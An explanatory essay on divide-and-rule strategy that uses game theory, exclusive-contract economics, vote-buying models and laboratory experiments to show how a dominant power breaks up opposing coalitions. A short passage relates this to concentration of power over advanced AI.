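# Divide-and-Rule Tactics and Side Payments Against Coalitions That Oppose a Dominant Power

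## Why coalitions against a dominant power can be split

Divide-and-rule means keeping opponents from acting together by dealing with them separately, through rewards, threats or distrust. Julius Caesar used it when he conquered Gaul in the 50s BC, allying with some tribes, intimidating others and fighting the rest a few at a time. By the time most of them had united under one commander, Vercingetorix, it was too late to drive the Romans out. Writers on law, history and politics have since applied the Latin maxim *divide et impera* to colonial government, labour disputes, lawsuits and much else. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, call it a "placeholder for a complex of ideas" because the situations resemble each other but the mechanisms and their consequences differ.

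Here, the leader is the dominant or rising actor that a coalition would restrain, such as an empire, a monopolist or a government. The coalition threshold is the number or weight of members that must hold together to stop the leader. If any three of five states can stop the leader, it has to detach three of them, but if all five are needed, detaching one is enough. The leader usually detaches a member through a separate deal, an agreement made without the rest of the coalition. The deal often includes a side payment, which is anything of value that a member gets for leaving or not joining, such as money, territory, market access or immunity. In international relations, a state's attempt to prevent or split a hostile alliance is called a wedge strategy.

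Such deals can be cheap because the leader compensates only the state it buys off, not the others that lose. Suppose that three states must all hold together to stop a leader, and that each would gain 10 if they did. The leader can end the coalition by paying any one of them 11. That state comes out 1 ahead, while the other two lose 10 each without compensation, so the leader has spent 11 to destroy cooperation worth 30. Economists call the other two states' losses an externality, meaning a loss or benefit that one member's choice imposes on others who had no part in it. They have studied this closely in exclusive contracts, which a monopolist uses to tie up some buyers and keep a rival seller out.

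A dominant power can create divisions among its opponents or exploit existing ones. Caesar found existing divisions in Gaul, where the tribes had long been raiding each other. Historians still disagree about British India. Some hold that officials stirred up hostility between Hindus and Muslims to weaken opposition to their rule, and others that officials governed through a division that already existed. Creating divisions can also reduce a ruler's tax revenue, because subjects who fight each other produce less. Side payments mostly exploit existing differences. The members of a coalition nearly always want somewhat different things, and a leader who knows what each of them wants can use those differences even if the members get on well.

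### The stag hunt

Posner and colleagues use two standard games to classify the tactics. They add a third party to each game who does not play but is harmed if the players cooperate. This third party can sabotage communication, pay bribes or impose penalties.

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Here the stag represents stopping the leader, and the hare represents whatever a member keeps by staying out of the fight. The payoffs in this table are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

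| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A stays out** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each player makes a definite choice. If both resist or both stay out, neither gains by changing course alone. A member that is sure its partner will resist has no reason to cheat, since it gets 10 by resisting and only 6 by staying out. But a member that resists alone gets 0, so resisting is worth the risk only if the partner will resist with a probability of at least 6/10. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) cites experiments in which players of a single-round stag hunt mostly coordinated on the better outcome. So a leader probably cannot count on a small coalition failing by itself, though laboratory subjects risk much less than a state does.

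Cutting communication works here because the two members could otherwise agree to resist together. The promise "I will resist if you do" is believable when the sender would want to keep it. If the leader intercepts letters, bans meetings or spreads a rumour that B is already negotiating, A has to guess whether B will resist. Once each member thinks the other is less than 60 percent likely to resist, neither does, although both would have preferred to resist together.

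A bribe has to cover what the member gives up by leaving. A member certain of its partner expects 10 from resisting and 6 from staying out, so its reservation price, the least it would accept for leaving, is 4. A member who thinks its partner is only 80 percent reliable expects 8 from resisting and will leave for anything above 2. Rumours that a partner is unreliable therefore lower the price of a bribe. The leader also needs to pay only one of the two, because B will stay out for nothing once it learns that A has sold out.

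The leader can spend even less by promising each member 5 if it stays out *while the other resists*. A member that stays out then gets 11 if the other resists and 6 if the other also stays out, while a member that resists gets 10 and 0 in the same two cases. Both members therefore stay out, and the leader never has to pay. This works only if the members believe that the leader would have paid.

Penalties can be selective in the same way. The leader need only threaten a member that resists alone. If failed solitary resistance leaves a member with −10 instead of 0, the confidence it needs in its partner rises from 60 to 80 percent. The threat can deter resistance without the leader ever carrying it out. A fine of more than 4 on everyone who resists would make staying out the better choice whatever the partner does, but a leader that could punish the whole coalition would hardly need to divide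 it.

### The repeated prisoners' dilemma

In a prisoners' dilemma, the members have a reason to cheat. For example, two countries might agree to keep up an embargo against the dominant power. Each benefits if the embargo holds, but each would do even better by trading secretly while the other complies. The payoffs below come from Shichijo (2019), *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game*; the embargo is only an illustration.

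| | B keeps the embargo | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the embargo** | 75, 75 | 10, 100 |
| **A cheats** | 100, 10 | 45, 45 |

If the game is played once, both countries cheat and get 45, but repetition can sustain the embargo. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose each country keeps the embargo until the other breaks it, then cheats in every round after that. A country that cheats first gains 25 now but loses 30 in every later round, a loss worth 30δ/(1−δ) today. The embargo holds if that loss is at least 25, which requires δ to be at least 5/11, or about 0.45.

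A leader can raise the required δ or pay to get around it. Blocking information is more effective than blocking promises, which achieves little because the embargo never depended on them. If the leader helps hide the illicit trade so that a partner discovers a breach one round late, the cheater collects 100 twice and the required δ rises to about 0.67. If the leader instead charges any country that keeps the embargo 15 per round, the required δ rises to about 0.73, and a charge above 30 makes the embargo worse than having none.

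The size of the bribe depends heavily on how much the member cares about the future, measured by δ. At a δ of 0.8, the member's later losses come to 120. Cheating brings the member 25 anyway, so the leader must add a little over 95. At a δ of 0.6, a little over 20 is enough. A government that expects to lose office within the year can therefore be bribed cheaply. The leader pays even the larger bribe only once, to one member. The embargo then collapses, and the other country drops from 75 to 45 a round with no compensation.

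Outsiders can also hold a coalition together. In Shichijo's model, two players meet only once, but a third player may meet each of them again later, and the prospect of punishment by the third player can make both cooperate in their single encounter.

Whether a real coalition looks more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how one describes it. McAdams, in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that legal scholars' habitual use of the dilemma obscures simple problems of coordination, including the stag hunt. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* makes the stronger claim in its title. The embargo shows why this is plausible. Suppose each country either keeps the embargo until the other breaks it or always cheats. At a δ of 0.8, each country's total is 375 if both choose the first plan and 225 if both always cheat. If they choose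 differently, the cheat gets 280 and the other gets 190. These totals are ordered as in a stag hunt, where cooperation is best for a country that trusts its partner and cheating is safer for one that does not. So in both games the leader is largely targeting the members' confidence in each other. Repetition does not guarantee that confidence. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, study leaders who take from some subjects and share part of the takings with others to buy their support, and show theoretically that repetition can have limited effect in deterring them.

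### Whom can a member trust?

A commitment problem arises when all parties prefer a deal to the alternative but cannot rely on each other to keep it. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. An effective sheriff could keep the peace, but without one, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated interaction does not solve the problem, because a gunslinger who misplaces his trust may be killed before the next round.

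This limits how far the repeated game can hold a coalition together. The embargo held because a cheated partner would still be there to retaliate. If one member's departure lets the leader crush the other for good, the partner can no longer retaliate, and the departing member is deterred only by the prospect of facing the leader alone.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts of power, including shifts caused by deals over things that affect future bargaining power. A separate deal between the dominant power and a coalition member is one of these. Once the deal has broken up the coalition, the dominant power is stronger in every later dealing with that member, who has to take its word for how it will behave then.

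The stag hunt payoffs give a rough idea of how this affects the price of leaving the coalition. A member sure of its partner would leave for a little over 4 if the leader were trustworthy. Now suppose that, once the coalition is gone, there is an even chance that the leader withholds the payment and cuts the member's payoff from 6 to 2. The promised payment must then exceed 12. Paying in advance lowers that threshold to 6, but the leader then risks the member keeping the money and returning to the coalition. A leader can hand over cash or a province on the day of signing, but it can only promise to show restraint in ten years' time.

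A leader's bad reputation therefore protects a coalition only while its members trust each other. A member who thinks its partner has a 30 percent chance of standing firm expects a payoff of 3 from resisting. Staying out gives it an average payoff of 4, even if it is then at the mercy of a leader who breaks its word half the time. The member may therefore accept a very small side payment to sign a deal that it half expects the leader to break.

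Coalition members also have to guess how far the dominant power means to go. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models divide-and-rule using this uncertainty alone. An attacker strikes one of two possible victims, who would both rather fight together than surrender, and rather surrender than fight alone. The second victim sees whether the first fights before deciding whether to join, so she does not risk fighting alone, as a player in a stag hunt does. She would join if she knew she was next, but she stays out when the attack could plausibly be about the first victim only. The paper cites the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who described eliminating the opposition slice by slice as "salami tactics", in which each party could see the attack on another as someone else's quarrel.

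In the worked example, a bystander loses 1 if she is conquered and 0.6 on average if she joins the fight, so she joins only if she puts the chance of being next above 60 percent. If the attacker's possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attack costs c, the chance that the bystander is also worth attacking is (1−c)/(1+c). This chance falls from 82 percent at a cost of 0.1 to 33 percent at a cost of 0.5, because a costly attack suggests that the attacker has a reason specific to the first victim. As the cost passes 0.25, the bystander's chance of being next drops below 60 percent and she can stay out, so the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94 percent. The size of the jump depends on which outcome the players are assumed to settle on, since united resistance remains possible above that cost, and the model cannot determine which of the two outcomes real victims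 would expect.

In the same model, a neutrality pact between the attacker and the second victim keeps the second victim out of the first victim's fight in two ways. It reassures the second victim by raising the penalty for attacking it later, and it makes joining the fight a breach of treaty. Under some conditions the pact even raises the chance that the second victim is eventually attacked, because it removes the joint resistance that would have deterred the attacker from starting. A collective-defence treaty instead penalizes refusing to help. If the penalty is large enough, the second victim joins even when it thinks the danger to itself is small.

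### Why the question arises for AI

If one company, government or person controlled far stronger AI than anyone else, others might want to restrain it, and some writers hope that spreading the technology widely would let them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. *Resilience via fragmented power* suggests having many AI systems, none too powerful, that would check each other roughly as people in a society do. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that money and military force are somewhat distributed today, so powerful actors can keep each other in check, and warns that AI may undo this. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* grants that spreading obedient AI (AI that does what its holder tells it to) among most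 people is intuitively appealing, but argues that it would put the means of mass destruction into too many hands. Spreading AI also has another weakness, which follows from the games above. Many holders of obedient AI can check a holder who seeks dominance only if enough of them act together, and a leader able to buy off or frighten them one at a time would never have to face their combined strength.

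## Buying some members to defeat all: the exclusive-contract model

An exclusive contract obliges a customer to buy from only one seller. In the 1970s Richard Posner and Robert Bork, of the Chicago school of antitrust, argued that a monopolist could not profit from using such contracts to keep a rival out. A monopoly price costs a customer more than it brings the seller, because the customer also goes without things it would have bought at a lower price. If the customer loses 12 and the seller gains 9, the seller has to pay at least 12 for a signature worth 9. Chen and Zápal (2022) sum up the argument in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, writing that two parties sign a contract only if it leaves them a surplus to share, so customers who sign must be getting some other benefit from it.

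The same objection applies to a leader facing a coalition. If each member loses more from the leader's dominance than the leader gains, paying the members to accept it seems unprofitable.

But the Chicago argument treats customers one at a time. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, considered a market with 100 customers and a rival that needs at least 15 of them to cover its costs. Once 86 have signed, only 14 are left and the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too, and will do so without being paid. "Naked" means that the contracts have no purpose except to exclude.

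This answer relies on each customer expecting the others to sign. If they all expected each other to refuse, they would refuse, and the rival would enter. In a 2000 comment, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that a monopolist can exclude the rival without relying on that expectation if it can offer different customers different terms, and that it does even better by approaching them one at a time. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) replied, thanking them for improving the analysis.

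The model carries over to coalitions term by term:

| Exclusive contracts | Coalition against a leader |
|---|---|
| Monopolist | Leader |
| Customer | Member |
| Exclusive contract | Separate deal |
| Payment for signing | Side payment |
| The rival enters the market | The coalition succeeds |
| Signatures needed to keep the rival out (N*) | Separate deals needed to defeat the coalition (N*) |

The leader makes its offers, and each of the N members signs or refuses. If fewer than N* sign, the coalition succeeds, and those who refused are free of the leader while those who signed remain under its terms. If N* or more sign, everyone comes under its terms. The leader gains g from each member under its terms, and that member loses a larger amount, L. The coalition threshold, the number of refusals needed to stop the leader, is N − N* + 1.

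### Three members

In a teaching example from Duke University (2015), the coalition has three members, with a gain of 9 and a loss of 12 for each, and the leader needs two signatures. Defeating the coalition is worth 27 to the leader.

Suppose first that the leader has to offer every member the same amount. Any offer below 12 leaves a member worse off than the coalition's success would, so members who can coordinate agree to refuse, and none has a reason to break the agreement. An offer of 12 would win them over but would cost the leader 36 in total. The leader can therefore win only if the members fail to coordinate. Landeo and Spier, who tested the model in the laboratory in *Naked Exclusion*, liken this version to a stag hunt.

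If the leader can make discriminatory offers, which differ between members, it can pay A and B 12 each and offer C nothing. A and B do as well as they would under a successful coalition, or slightly better if the leader adds a penny, and C cannot stop the leader alone. The leader spends 24 and keeps 3. Talking does not help the members, because nothing C could say would make A or B prefer to refuse. The coalition's success is worth 12 to C, so C would gladly pay A to refuse, but members cannot pay each other in this model.

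The leader can do better by making its offers in sequence, with each member knowing what the earlier ones chose. If A refuses, the leader will still buy B and C for 24, because doing so gains it 27. A comes under the leader's terms whatever it does, so it signs for nothing. B then signs for nothing too, because if it refused, the leader would pay C 12 and gain 18 from B and C. The leader gets its two signatures without paying anyone, and each of the three members loses 12.

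For any number of members, a uniform offer that compensates everyone costs NL and brings in Ng, which is always a loss. Discriminatory offers cost N*L, so if Ng is greater than N*L, the leader wins against members who coordinate perfectly. The price of sequential offers depends on what the leader would do after each possible refusal.

### A hundred members

Now suppose there are 100 members, the leader gains 10 from each, each loses 14, and the leader needs 94 signatures. Seven refusals would stop it. Paying 94 members at once would cost 1,316 for a gain of 1,000, so the coalition seems safe. The leader could afford to buy at most 71 members. If it needed only 60, it could pay them 840 and keep 160. Those 60 would break even, and the other 40 would lose a total of 560.

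Yet a leader that needs all 94 signatures can get them for nothing by approaching the members in turn. Suppose 93 have signed and seven have yet to choose, so the leader needs one more signature. If the first six of the seven refuse, the last one is pivotal, meaning that its choice alone decides whether the coalition succeeds. It can demand 14, and the leader will pay, because the signature brings all seven remaining members under its terms for a gain of 70. The member just before it can foresee that refusing would only earn the last member 14, so it signs for nothing. By the same reasoning, the first of the seven also signs for nothing.

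One can find out whether the leader ever gets that far by working out how many signatures it must already hold, after a given number of refusals, to make continuing worthwhile.

| Refusals so far | Signatures that make it worth continuing |
|---|---|
| 7 | 94 (out of reach, since only 93 members are left) |
| 6 | 79 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 4 or fewer | 0 |

After six refusals, every remaining member is pivotal and costs 14 to sign. The leader keeps its 10 from each member already signed even if the coalition succeeds, so only the 10 from each of the others is still at stake. With *s* signatures, signing all the remaining members costs 14 × (94 − *s*) and secures 10 × (100 − *s*). Both amounts are 210 at 79 signatures, and with fewer the leader gives up.

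After five refusals, the leader has to pay only until it holds 79 signatures. From then on, a sixth refusal would not stop it, so nobody is pivotal and the rest sign without payment. If the leader already holds *s* signatures, reaching 79 costs 14 × (79 − *s*), which is worthwhile if *s* is at least 26.5, or 27 in whole signatures. After four refusals, the leader has to pay only until it holds 27 signatures. Starting from none, that costs 378 for a gain of 1,000. The formula gives a threshold of about −155, so the leader would continue even with no signatures.

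The first member can work out that if it refuses, the leader will carry on and win anyway. The same is true for every member after it, so they all sign without payment and lose 1,400 between them, although any seven could have prevented this by refusing.

The thresholds fall quickly because each step multiplies their distance from 100 by L/(L − g), which here is 14/4, or 3.5. The distance grows from 6 to 21 to about 73, and the next step takes it past 100. With the same gains and losses, the coalition holds only if three refusals are enough to stop the leader; if it takes four, the leader wins without paying anyone.

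A smaller gain weakens the leader's position. At a gain of 5 per member instead of 10, it has to pay the first 24 members in full, for a total of 336, and gets the other 70 signatures for free. At a gain of 4, it doesn't try. Segal and Whinston found that, in general, the leader first compensates pivotal members, then signs up the rest for free once their refusal would make no difference. The members approached early do better than the others, even when all are equally important to the coalition.

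A leader that pays nothing for signatures still needs money, because the first member signs only because it believes that the leader could and would spend 378 if the first four members refused. If the members knew that the leader had only 200 to spend, the calculation would have to be redone with that lower limit.

It is unclear how often monopolists do anything like this. Rasmusen and colleagues note in their reply that the three most relevant United States Supreme Court decisions involved facts that clearly violate the model's assumptions, so those cases don't show whether naked exclusion ever happens. They also warn that exclusive dealing often serves legitimate purposes. Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley (2013), in *Exclusive Dealing*, say that scholars have largely accepted Bork's view while modelling special cases, some of them plausible, in which the contracts do harm.

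### Secret offers

In Segal and Whinston's model, every member sees every offer the leader makes. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2015) shows that secret offers can make the plan of buying some members and ignoring the others fail.

In the three-member example, the plan is to pay A and B 12 each and give C nothing. But the leader could offer 1 to C and drop the payment to A. C sees only its own offer. If it still believes that A and B are each getting 12, it thinks the coalition is lost and takes the 1. The leader then has B and C for 13 instead of 24. Because the leader would always be tempted to do this, members cannot rationally expect it to stick to the plan, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

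Whether the plan works depends on what C believes about the offers to A and B. A member with what economists call passive beliefs does not change its mind about the others' offers when it receives an unexpected one. A member with wary beliefs assumes that the leader has chosen the best offers to the others, given the unexpected one it has just made. The plan fails in both cases. It would work if C assumed that everyone had received the same unexpected offer, because C would then expect A and B to refuse 1 and would refuse it too. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer find such beliefs unrealistic, because they require C to think that the leader is making bad offers or misjudging how members will respond.

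Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives a more general reason. A leader that deals privately cannot commit to compensating one member for the harm from its deals with the others. A leader may want to announce its offers because doing so provides that commitment. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer suggest that discriminatory contracts might still appear in practice because of binding public announcements or clear rules about who qualifies for payment. In *Private contracting with externalities* (2017), they extend the result to labour relations and the settlement of lawsuits, among other things.

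Secrecy does not protect members who distrust each other. If each expects the others to sign, all of them sign without payment, whatever they believe about unexpected offers. A secretive leader therefore has trouble buying off a coalition whose members coordinate well, but can still exploit one whose members are pessimistic. The effect of secrecy is less clear when the leader makes offers in turn. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer call that case "tricky" because it is hard to say what a member should infer from an unexpected offer. The leader might or might not still be able to defeat 100 members without paying them.

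### Members of unequal weight

The 100 members are interchangeable, which real coalition members seldom are. Chen and Zápal give members different sizes, make each member's gain and loss proportional to its size, and let the leader win once the combined size of the members it has signed reaches a threshold.

This produces veto members, without whom the leader cannot break the coalition however many others it buys. A veto member can always demand full compensation because its refusal would save the coalition. Suppose a small member would lose 12 and a large one 24, and the leader would gain 9 from the small member and 18 from the large one but needs the large member's signature. If the leader makes both offers at once, it pays the large member 24 and the small one nothing, and keeps 3 of its total gain of 27.

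If the leader approaches the small member first, the small member knows that if it refuses, the leader will buy the large one, paying 24 to gain 27. It therefore signs without payment. The leader now has its 9 from the small member, so buying the large one would mean paying 24 to gain only 18 more, and it stops there. The coalition succeeds and the large member goes free, but the small member is stuck with a bad deal that it signed for fear of a purchase that never happened. Sequential offers save the coalition in this case, although they are worse for it when members are alike.

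A veto member gives the coalition as a whole some protection but may not protect the members without a veto. In Chen and Zápal's model, when the leader's gain per unit of size is high enough and there is at least one veto member, the leader signs up all the non-veto members without paying them and leaves the veto members alone. If there are no veto members, a leader with gains that high defeats the coalition without paying anyone.

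A large member without a veto can be in a weak position. Suppose two small members would lose 100 each and a large one would lose 150. The leader would gain 42, 42 and 63 from them, or 147 in all, and can win by signing either the large member or both small ones. Buying the large one costs 150 and buying both small ones costs 200, so neither seems worth it. But if the leader pays one small member 100, it could then win by paying the other small one 100 for a further gain of 105. The large member sees that refusing would no longer save the coalition and signs for nothing, so the leader wins for 100 by signing one more member than it needs.

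A uniform offer can also be profitable when members differ in size. If a leader needs the combined weight of six small members, it might offer 12 to each of them and to one member four times as large. The small members accept because 12 covers their loss. The large member would lose 48, but it accepts because the small members already give the leader the weight it needs. The leader pays 84 in total and gains 90, which is 9 for each of the ten units of weight.

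Chen and Zápal also find cases in which the leader makes an offer it knows a small member will refuse, because the refusal weakens the next member's position, so a failed negotiation does not always mean the leader has miscalculated. They connect these cases to Norway's postal service, which sought exclusive places in shops and failed to reach agreement with some of the retailers it approached.

### Members who can act together

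Rasmusen and colleagues still list the victims' inability to coordinate among the conditions for naked exclusion. The examples above suggest that whether this condition is necessary depends on what coordination means. Members who can do no more than agree on what to do will defeat a uniform offer, but not always a discriminatory one.

Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, rule out coordination failures from the start and ask how an unwelcome leader would proceed. In their model, a member that stays free is better off the more others stay free. If the leader can approach each member only once, it first makes good offers to several members at once. With fewer members left free, it then approaches the rest one by one with much worse offers, close to the lowest value that staying free could have.

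If the leader can keep making offers, the members may be able to hold out for a while. The delay can be very long when everyone is patient, but it always ends, and the members' average payoff over time stays clearly below what they would have had without the leader. The delay they gain by coordinating could still be very valuable if something outside the model, such as a change of government, might remove the leader in the meantime.

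Another way to beat coordinated members is to bribe more of them than necessary. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find that the cheapest way to guarantee that a committee passes a proposal is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each member accepts because the proposal looks certain to pass anyway. A committee is more expensive to capture if it requires a larger majority or its members are more diverse, and cheaper if it has more members or they vote in turn. A coalition might therefore become easier to buy as it admits more members, even if breaking it takes as many defections as before.

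### Bribes that the leader never pays

So far, each payment has depended only on whether its recipient signs. Dal Bó (2000), in *Bribing Voters*, considers a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours for a very low price. The neighbours decide by majority vote, and each would lose, say, 12 from the sale. The developer promises each neighbour 13 for voting yes, but only if exactly one of the other two also votes yes. One neighbour's payoffs are then as follows.

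| The other two | Vote yes | Vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 0 |
| One votes yes, one votes no | 1 | 0 |
| Both vote yes | −12 | −12 |

Voting yes is never worse than voting no and is sometimes better. If all three vote yes for this reason, no single vote is decisive and the developer owes nothing. She gets the land even if the project is worth only 1 to her and costs the neighbours 36. The promise works like the one in the stag hunt that paid a member for staying out only if its partner resisted. A single owner would have demanded at least 12, so a decision can be cheaper to corrupt when several people share it.

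It is also stable for all three neighbours to vote no, because a neighbour who is sure the other two will vote no gains nothing by switching. Dal Bó expects them to vote yes, because that is safer if there is any chance that the other two will split. The developer can remove the doubt by adding a tiny payment for a yes vote that does not decide the outcome. Voting yes is then strictly better whatever the others do, so an informal agreement to vote no fails.

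The neighbours must believe her promises. If they trust only promises that she could cover from her gain, she can still win at almost no cost as long as her gain exceeds the losses of two of them. She avoids paying for a majority because the neighbours believe she could afford one, so it helps her to look rich. Simpler bribes are much more expensive. If she can pay only for a yes vote regardless of how the others vote, or only for the overall result because the ballot is secret, the price rises to about 24.

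Pivotal bribes fail when the sale requires everyone's consent, because each neighbour can then block it and has to be paid. A leader faces the same problem if it needs a separate deal with every member of a coalition.

The neighbours can also protect themselves with a binding agreement made before the developer arrives. Suppose it lets anyone who votes no collect 5 from each of the other two. If all three vote no, the payments cancel out. If the others vote yes, a neighbour who votes no receives 10, so the developer has to offer each of them at least 10, or 30 in total, to get three yes votes. Buying only two votes costs more, because she also has to cover their losses from the sale. If the project is worth 27 to her, she gives up. The neighbours never have to pay each other anything, but each has to believe that the others could collect.

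A leader able to make every deal depend on everyone's answer may have a better option than breaking up the coalition. Segal finds that such a leader would choose the outcome with the largest total benefit and threaten anyone who rejects its terms with the worst available punishment. In the example with 100 members, the leader would charge each one up to 14 to stay free, threatening that the other 99 will sign if it does not pay, and would collect 1,400 instead of 1,000. This resembles tribute more than divide-and-rule, though the leader still relies on each member's fear of what the others will do. Segal doubts that such schemes work in large groups. If each reply has a small chance of going astray, one member's answer hardly affects the result, so the threat loses its force.

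### Coalitions of states

Courts enforce exclusive contracts, so customers who sign one cannot easily get out of it. The free victory over 100 members depends on this. They sign for nothing because they think the outcome is settled, not because they like the deal. If they could cancel at the end, many would return to the coalition as soon as seven others looked ready to hold out, and 94 signatures would not defeat it. Between states, the leader has to count only the members that cannot easily return, for example because they have disbanded their armies or let in its garrisons. It may have to pay for such steps even when it could get a promise of neutrality for nothing.

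The commitment problem also applies to the leader's own promises. Dal Bó assumes that the developer pays what she owes, since someone who deals with many committees over the years wants to keep a good reputation. A state that has just removed the last obstacle to its dominance may care less about its reputation.

A member that leaves can still share in the coalition's success. A customer who has signed an exclusive contract keeps paying the monopoly price even if the rival enters the market, but a state that makes a separate peace may be as safe as anyone if the remaining allies win, unless they punish it for leaving. A state that is confident its allies can manage without it will leave for almost nothing.

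In a market, the customer's loss exceeds the monopolist's gain because a high price prevents some worthwhile trade. This need not be true between states. A government may value dominance over a region more than the governments there value their independence, or more than they value the province or right it is asking for. It could then compensate all of them and still come out ahead, so the Chicago objection would not arise. If instead it gains little from each member while each would lose a lot, the coalition may be too expensive even for a patient leader making one offer after another, as in the case with a gain of 4.

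Members in the model also know exactly how many signatures the leader needs and what each is worth to it, whereas governments have to guess at both. A government may leave the coalition for nothing, when it could have demanded full compensation, because it wrongly thinks its departure will make no difference, or it may hold out for a price the leader has no need to pay because it wrongly thinks its departure is decisive.

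States cannot easily copy the agreement that protects Dal Bó's neighbours, because no court would make a deserter pay its former allies.

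## Laboratory tests of separate offers

In the exclusive-contract model, members accept any payment that leaves them better off, and each expects the others to do the same. Economists have tested this by paying students to play the leader and the members. The leaders broke up many of the coalitions, but they usually paid much more than the model's cheapest strategies require, because members refused low offers.

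*Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) reports an experiment with 198 students at the University of Copenhagen. Each group had a leader and two members, and the coalition succeeded only if both members refused the leader's offers. The payoffs, in points, were as follows:

| | Leader | Each member |
|---|---|---|
| Both members refuse | 50 | 500 |
| At least one accepts | 500, minus the payments it makes | 165, plus the payment if it accepted one |

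When a coalition fails, each member therefore loses 335 and the leader gains 450, before any payments. The leader's gain is enough to compensate one member in full but not both. The students played 20 rounds and changed partners after each. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention a rival seller. Each student played only one of four versions.

| The leader's offers | Students | Coalitions that failed | Average cost per success | Model's prediction |
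|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same to both members | 45 | 53% | 286 | Any failure rate, depending on what members expect |
| Different, made at once | 54 | 59% | 254 | 100%, for at most 336 |
| In turn, first amount public | 45 | 81% | 248 | 100%, for 0 or 1 |
| In turn, first amount hidden | 54 | 74% | 261 | 100%, for 0 or 1 |

With uniform offers, members refused 65 percent of the time, but more than half of the coalitions failed because one acceptance was enough to break them. The average offer was 194, and a member who accepted it ended up with 359 for certain. A member who refused got 500 if the partner also refused and 165 otherwise, so refusing made sense only if the partner was at least 58 percent likely to refuse. Members refused offers of about this size 64 percent of the time, so refusing was slightly better on average.

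### Letting the members talk

The Copenhagen students could not communicate. Landeo and Spier (2009) also used a leader and two members, but in some versions they let the members tell each other what they intended to do. Although these statements were not binding, fewer coalitions failed when members could communicate and the leader had to make them both the same offer. Leaders responded by offering more.

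Talking helped members less against discriminatory offers. Leaders turned to divide-and-rule offers, which favoured one member over the other, and broke more coalitions than leaders who had to treat both alike. This fits the three-member example, where talking did not help. Boone and colleagues attribute the gap to better coordination against uniform offers, so it does not mean that talking harmed the members.

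Where members could not talk, leaders gained no clear advantage in either experiment from being free to make different offers. In Copenhagen the difference between 53 and 59 percent was not statistically significant. Leaders seldom used the strategy that guarantees success in the model, which is to offer one member more than 335 and the other almost nothing. Leaders facing two strangers did better by relying on their distrust than by trying to buy one of them. The one-sided offers made up only 27 percent of the pairs and earned the leader 119 on average, compared with 183 for all other pairs and 208 for moderate offers to both members. Fully compensating one member left the leader with at most 164, and 28 percent of the coalitions still held.

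Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, a survey of this research, reports that coalitions also failed more often when a person chose the offers than when a computer repeated offers that human leaders had made earlier. Landeo suggests that members who think a person has treated them fairly want to return the favour.

Outsiders can help coalition members coordinate. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier 2012) added a fourth player who could not accept or refuse offers and who gained only if both members refused. When this player could write to the members, fewer coalitions failed and leaders made more generous offers. A country that would benefit from a coalition's success may therefore be able to strengthen the coalition without paying anyone, at least while the members are still unsure of each other.

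Smith, whose experiment Landeo also summarizes, varied the number of members and the share of them that the leader needed. Leaders that needed a larger share broke fewer coalitions, while the number of members made no significant difference. Leaders had to make the same offer to every member, so the experiment does not show whether needing a larger share would also hinder a leader that can favour some members.

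### Why the first member wants to be paid

In the Copenhagen experiment, leaders who made offers one at a time offered the first member more than 180 on average, although the model predicts that the first member will sign for nothing. First members almost never accepted 35 or less. Once the first member had accepted, the leader nearly always offered the second next to nothing, as the model predicts.

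Boone and colleagues compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People often reject small shares, and proposers learn to offer more. But first members also had a practical reason to hold out, since the second member might refuse too. After a refusal, more than a third of leaders offered the second member 335 or less, which second members seldom accepted. Second members also turned down between a quarter and a third of the offers above 335. A second member offered 340 would gain only 5 by accepting, while its partner would lose 335, so a little loyalty or resentment of the leader could have been enough to make it refuse.

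When the first member's offer was public, the coalition survived 49 percent of the time after the first member refused. Refusing was therefore worth about 329 to the first member, which should have accepted only payments above 164. The average offer was 182. When the first member's offer was hidden, the coalition survived 57 percent of first refusals, so the break-even payment was about 191. The average offer was 186. Given how people played the second stage, leaders paid roughly what a signature was worth. The model's price of zero depends on the leader always buying the second member and the second member always selling.

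The leader still earned the most by making offers in turn, with 214 when the first amount was public and 194 when it was hidden, against 143 with uniform offers. The two members' combined earnings fell from 791 with uniform offers to 658 when the first amount was public and 693 when it was hidden. When the first amount was public, the leader's cost also fell with practice over the 20 rounds, but it stayed far above zero.

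### What a secret offer hides

In theory, a leader that makes secret offers cannot convince one member that it has already bought another. Consistent with this, Landeo and Spier reported that secret offers made it harder for the leader to break the coalition profitably. Yet in a 2009 working paper, Boone and colleagues found that discriminatory offers had to be both sequential and secret to break more coalitions than uniform ones.

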